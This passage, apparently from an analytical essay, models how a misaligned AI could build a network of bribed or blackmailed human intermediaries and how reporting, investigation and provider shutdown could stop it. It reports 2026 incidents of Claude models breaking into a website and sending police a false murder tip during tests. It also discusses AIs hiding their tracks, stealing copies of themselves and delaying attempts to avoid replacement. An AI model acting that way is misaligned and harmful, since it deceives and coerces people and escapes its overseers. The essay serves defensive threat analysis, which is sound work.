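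The need for human intermediaries also depends on institutions' procedures. Laptop hosts were useful because employers sent computers to a home address without meeting the person who lived there. A host is unnecessary if an employer lets staff use their own computers, and much less useful if new staff must collect the laptop in person with a passport, because someone resembling the supposed worker would have to appear.

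The use of force is the hardest job for an AI to automate through persuasion. Ordinary robots are too slow and conspicuous to be good at burglary, and armies own most of the machines designed to hurt people. An AI could gain control of those machines if an army put it in charge of them or if it hacked their software, but neither route relies on persuasion alone.

No robot can replace the councillor while the law requires an elected person to vote. The clerk is easier to replace. If the town hall lets an AI system handle requests for planning files, the housing agent has to get its request past the system and any employee who still checks what the system releases, instead of finding a person who will take a bribe.

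## Who would notice, and would they act in time?

Every person an AI recruits can also expose it, but a clerk who becomes suspicious can't stop the AI alone. Someone has to notice that something is wrong and then report it. Investigators have to connect that report with others and recognize, for example, that a tenant's lost savings and a clerk's unexplained income are parts of one operation. Finally, someone with authority over the AI, such as its developer or a court, has to act.

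In the collapse model, noticing roughly corresponds to the exposure rate, *d*. The other three tasks make up *c*, the chance that one exposure brings down the whole network. If half of all exposures lead to a report, investigators trace a fifth of the reports to the AI, and somebody acts on half of those, *c* is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%. At that value, the AI had a 29% chance of reaching 100 intermediaries. If only 4% of exposures led to a report, *c* would fall to 0.4% and the AI's chance would rise to 91%.

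### From friendly emails to threats

| Step | Who could notice | Why they might report it | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The tenant or a relative | The savings are gone | The emails look like ordinary friendship |
| Bribe, refused | The clerk | The clerk has done nothing wrong | Deleting the email is easier |
| Bribe, accepted | The clerk or a colleague | Guilt, or fear of getting caught later | The clerk has committed a crime |
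| Threat | The councillor | The councillor wants it to stop | The secret may come out |

The agent's actions get easier to notice as the sequence goes on. A daughter who dislikes her father's new pen friend has little to tell the police, because it is legal to befriend someone by email and ask for a donation. The councillor knows that somebody is making threats, but by then the agent already has the planning file and a compromised clerk.

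Willingness to report doesn't rise as steadily. A clerk who turns down the money is probably more likely to report the offer than anyone else in the sequence is to report what happened to them, while a clerk who takes it may be the least likely to report anything.

### How many people tell the authorities?

Most people who face extortion or pay bribes seem not to tell the authorities. Mexico's national victim survey has found year after year that well over nine in ten extortion attempts are never investigated, mostly because the victims don't report them. Most of these attempts come by phone, and most targets pay nothing. People who hang up on an extortionist may feel they have nothing to report, although reporting the call would help investigators find the people who paid. Across all crimes, Mexicans who don't go to the authorities most often say that reporting would waste their time or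 that they don't trust the authorities.

In a 2016 survey of Nigeria by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime and the national statistics bureau, fewer than one in twenty people who had paid a bribe had reported it to an official body. Many of the others said they hadn't because bribery was normal or nobody would care. Shame matters more in sextortion, in which someone threatens to share sexual images of the victim. In *Sextortion of Minors* (2018), Wolak, Finkelhor and colleagues surveyed 1,385 young victims. About half had told nobody, and few had gone to the police.

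None of these figures applies directly to the clerk or the councillor. Nigerians who pay an official for a routine service are in a different position from a British official who takes money from a stranger, and a councillor can afford a lawyer. Still, a reporting rate of one half seems optimistic for people with something to hide.

### Letting one side go free

In 2011 the economist Kaushik Basu, then an adviser to India's finance ministry, proposed a way to get more people to report harassment bribes, which officials demand for services people are already entitled to. In a typical complaint quoted by Ideas for India, an economics website, a man in Tamil Nadu objected when an inspector wanted 750 rupees on top of a 1,000-rupee passport fee, and the inspector threatened that the passport would never arrive. Indian law punished both sides, so a person who paid and then complained was confessing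 to a crime. Basu wanted to make paying such a bribe legal, return the money if the official was convicted, and double the official's fine, so that officials would expect complaints and stop asking for bribes.

The economist Jean Drèze objected that immunity might make paying seem acceptable, so fewer people would refuse. He also thought that slow courts would discourage complaints, and that people would fear officials who kept their jobs.

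Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues (2013), in *Letting the Briber Go Free*, tested the idea on 360 students in Hyderabad, who played a bribery game once for real money. This time the instructions called the players officials and citizens. An official could provide a service honestly, which gave both players 500 rupees, or demand a bribe of up to 200. A citizen who refused to pay ended up with 50 rupees. A citizen who paid could either keep quiet, leaving a 5% chance that the official would be fined, or report the bribe, raising the chance to 40%. The researchers chose 40% because roughly that share of reported bribes in India leads to a penalty.

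For a bribe of 150 rupees, the citizen's average earnings were as follows.

| Who is liable | Pay quietly | Pay and report |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 295 rupees | 260 rupees |
| Only the official, and the citizen gets the bribe back | 307.5 rupees | 360 rupees |

Basu's rule therefore turned reporting from a small loss into a gain. Citizens paid and reported in 59% of their decisions, up from 25%, and paid quietly in 19%, down from 58%. They refused about as often as before, so Drèze's worry about refusals didn't come true in the laboratory. Fewer officials demanded a bribe (11 out of 45, down from 17 out of 45), but a difference that small could be due to chance.

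In a third version, an official who escaped a fine could spend 50 rupees to take 150 from the citizen who had complained. This made no financial sense, but 44% of officials did it. Citizens reported less, and 17 of 45 officials demanded bribes again. Abbink and colleagues also found that people reported large demands much more often than small ones, even when reporting a small one would have left them with more money. An extortionist who asks for little at a time might therefore go unreported for longer.

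### What would help the clerk?

Basu's rule would protect the wrong side in the housing agent's bribe. The agent pays the bribe and can't go to prison anyway, while the clerk who takes it would face double the fine. The rule may also encourage bribes that benefit both sides. Abbink and colleagues cite an experiment by Engel, Görg and Yu in which punishing only the official led to more corrupt deals of this kind.

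The clerk needs the reverse, leniency for an official who reports the bribe. In the earlier example, confessing cost the clerk £60,000, exposure would cost £150,000, and supplying a second file cost about £3,500 in risk and guilt. Confessing was the better choice only if the chance of exposure after supplying the file was above about 38%. If leniency cut the cost of confessing to £15,000, that threshold would fall to about 8%. The agent could still bribe clerks, but blackmailing them afterwards would be much harder.

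Leniency also gives clerks who know about it less reason to refuse the first bribe. A town hall could limit this effect by making clerks hand over the money and by helping only those who come forward before investigators find them.

Competition authorities let the first company to confess to a cartel, a group of companies that secretly fix prices, escape its fine while the others pay. This gives each company a reason to confess before the others do. An AI that bribes a clerk has no fine to escape, so the same offer wouldn't give it a reason to confess first. But if it has bribed several clerks, each could have a reason to confess before the others. The clerks wouldn't know about each other if the AI used a different invented name with each, so the authorities would have to announce publicly that an AI that bribes one clerk tends to bribe others.

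Immunity is much less useful to someone whose secret is embarrassing but legal. That person needs privacy, and English courts often stop the press from naming people who report blackmail. The councillor's hidden stake is harder to deal with, because voters have a legitimate interest in knowing about it.

Protection against retaliation would help both of them. An AI that stays active after a complaint can publish the secret, just as officials in the experiment could punish citizens after escaping a fine. Reporting would be safer if police could get the AI switched off within hours rather than months, so they would probably receive more reports.

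### Putting the reports together

In the housing agent's case, the tenant's family might call a fraud hotline, a clerk who refused a bribe might tell the town hall's auditor, and the councillor might go to the police, so each office would see only one ordinary crime.

Suppose a network loses about 25 people while growing to 100 intermediaries, each loss has a 20% chance of leading to a report, and an investigator who has three reports can see the pattern. If all reports go to one office, the network has a 13% chance of reaching 100 intermediaries before the third report arrives. If the reports go at random to ten offices that don't share them, the network has an 87% chance of reaching 100 before any one office has three.

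Collecting every report in one place would also produce many false alarms, because most suspicious approaches come from human criminals, many of whom also use AI to write their messages. Suppose that ten out of 10,000 approaches in a month come from a misaligned AI. A test that recognises nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce about 109 alarms, about 100 of them false. After checking fifty false alarms, investigators might stop taking the alarms seriously.

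An AI's provider may be better placed to connect the cases, because its records could include the letters to the tenant, the clerk and the councillor, but it still has to search them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company's real website in four separate test runs. Anthropic's first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a batch that included another break-in. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic came across this batch while preparing material for METR, the outside organisation investigating the incidents.

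### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page. Its instructions prohibited submitting "anything destructive" but did not prohibit submitting forms.

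The department's system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the company found the tip while reviewing old test transcripts. It had started the review in July with its cybersecurity tests and left tests it considered lower-risk until last. Anthropic stopped the automated test on the day it found the tip, and says it told the police as soon as it had finished its technical review.

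Nobody in Philadelphia was likely to notice the tip, since it led to no phone call, payment or arrest. A network of bribed clerks, by contrast, would involve many people who could complain. But Anthropic had a complete record of what the model did, and the model had no plan to keep hidden. The same is true of the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, where the company says Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. An AI that hid its tracks could presumably go unnoticed for longer.

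### How far could a network grow in that time?

In the growth model's main example, a network doubles every 1.7 months. The table shows how much such a network would grow during four real delays, two of them from the Philadelphia case.

| Real event | Delay | Growth in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia tip, until Anthropic found it | 72 days | 2.6 times |
| Philadelphia tip, until the police knew | 81 days | 2.9 times |
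| A visa application sent by an Anthropic model in May, until the State Department knew | About 5 months | 7 times |
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January, until Anthropic found it | About 7 months | 16 times |

The delay matters most when the first useful warning comes late. If investigators need three reports and one in five exposures leads to a report, the network will have about 61 intermediaries when the third report arrives, and about 180 if action takes another 81 days. If half of all exposures lead to reports, those numbers fall to about 25 and a little over 70. Better reporting would therefore give investigators more time than it first appears to.

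At the slower growth rates in the model, a network takes almost three years to double, so even a seven-month delay would let it grow by only 15%. How dangerous these delays are depends on the actual growth rate, which nobody has measured. But an AI that needs only one clerk and one councillor may finish before the first report arrives, even if it recruits slowly.

Providers have also caught human misuse of their models only after it had partly succeeded. By the time OpenAI announced that it had banned the Russian accounts behind the sham research centre in Latin America, the centre had published more than 60 articles. The criminal who used Claude for extortion in 2025 had stolen data from at least 17 organisations. We can't tell from these counts how many days detection took, but both operations ran through the providers' own services.

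### Switching off many copies at once

Once a provider notices a problem, it can act much faster than the police can against a human gang. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts from its cybersecurity tests, found signs of trouble, and stopped all such tests the same day, without having to find each running copy of the AI.

Stopping a test causes little disruption, however. If the housing agent's model also answered letters for thousands of other companies, switching it off would interrupt all of them, and the provider might want more evidence than one councillor's account before doing so. It could suspend the one agent instead, which would be enough unless copies elsewhere were running the same scheme.

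A provider can't switch off a model that runs on someone else's computers. Anyone can download some capable models and run them privately, and an AI that had stolen a copy of itself could be in the same position. Investigators would then have to find the machines and persuade their owners or a foreign government to act. Such an AI would resemble the Russia-based recruiters of saboteurs, who constantly lose helpers but stay out of reach themselves. Closing an account stops an agent that exists only on the provider's servers, but a banned human operator can sign up for another company's model.

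### Would early failures serve as a warning?

Some people expect early failures to give us enough warning to protect ourselves. Weaker AI systems would try to bribe or threaten people and fail, the public would hear about it, and companies and governments would strengthen their defences before a more capable system tried. Others expect each failure to look like an isolated fault, which its developer would fix while no one else strengthened their defences.

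Events in 2026 partly support the hopeful view. The break-ins Anthropic found in July led it to search its older tests, where it found the Philadelphia tip. The company then suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Governments also responded quickly once they knew. When the White House announced an agreement with AI companies on 29 September, the vice-president still preferred working with them to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). President Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

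Ten days later, after hearing about the Anthropic incidents, the White House's AI task force announced that companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair the damage. It called this "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026). Within another week, two senators asked for mandatory safety standards and independent testing (CyberScoop, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, 2026).

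Some evidence also supports the gloomier view. The task force didn't say what would happen to a company that stayed silent. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the main US civilian cybersecurity agency had no visible part in the project. Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that the incidents had minimal real-world impact. That seems accurate, but it also makes them easy to forget. A duty to disclose incidents can't help with the ones a company hasn't found, and the January break-in went unnoticed through six months of further testing.

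Fixing visible failures can also remove the warning signs of a danger that remains. For example, training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of a blackmail test improved its behaviour mainly on that test. A developer that corrects a model only when it catches the model trying to gain influence might end up with one that tries in less noticeable ways.

Much depends on whether people recognise that an AI was behind an early failed bribe or threat. If a town hall learned that an AI agent had offered its clerk money, the story would probably reach newspapers and other town halls within days. If the email seemed to come from a crooked property developer, an auditor would file it with similar cases and nobody would count it as a warning about AI. A cautious AI might avoid early attempts, but it would then have to succeed with its first real bribe and threat, probably before the company that developed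 it replaced it.
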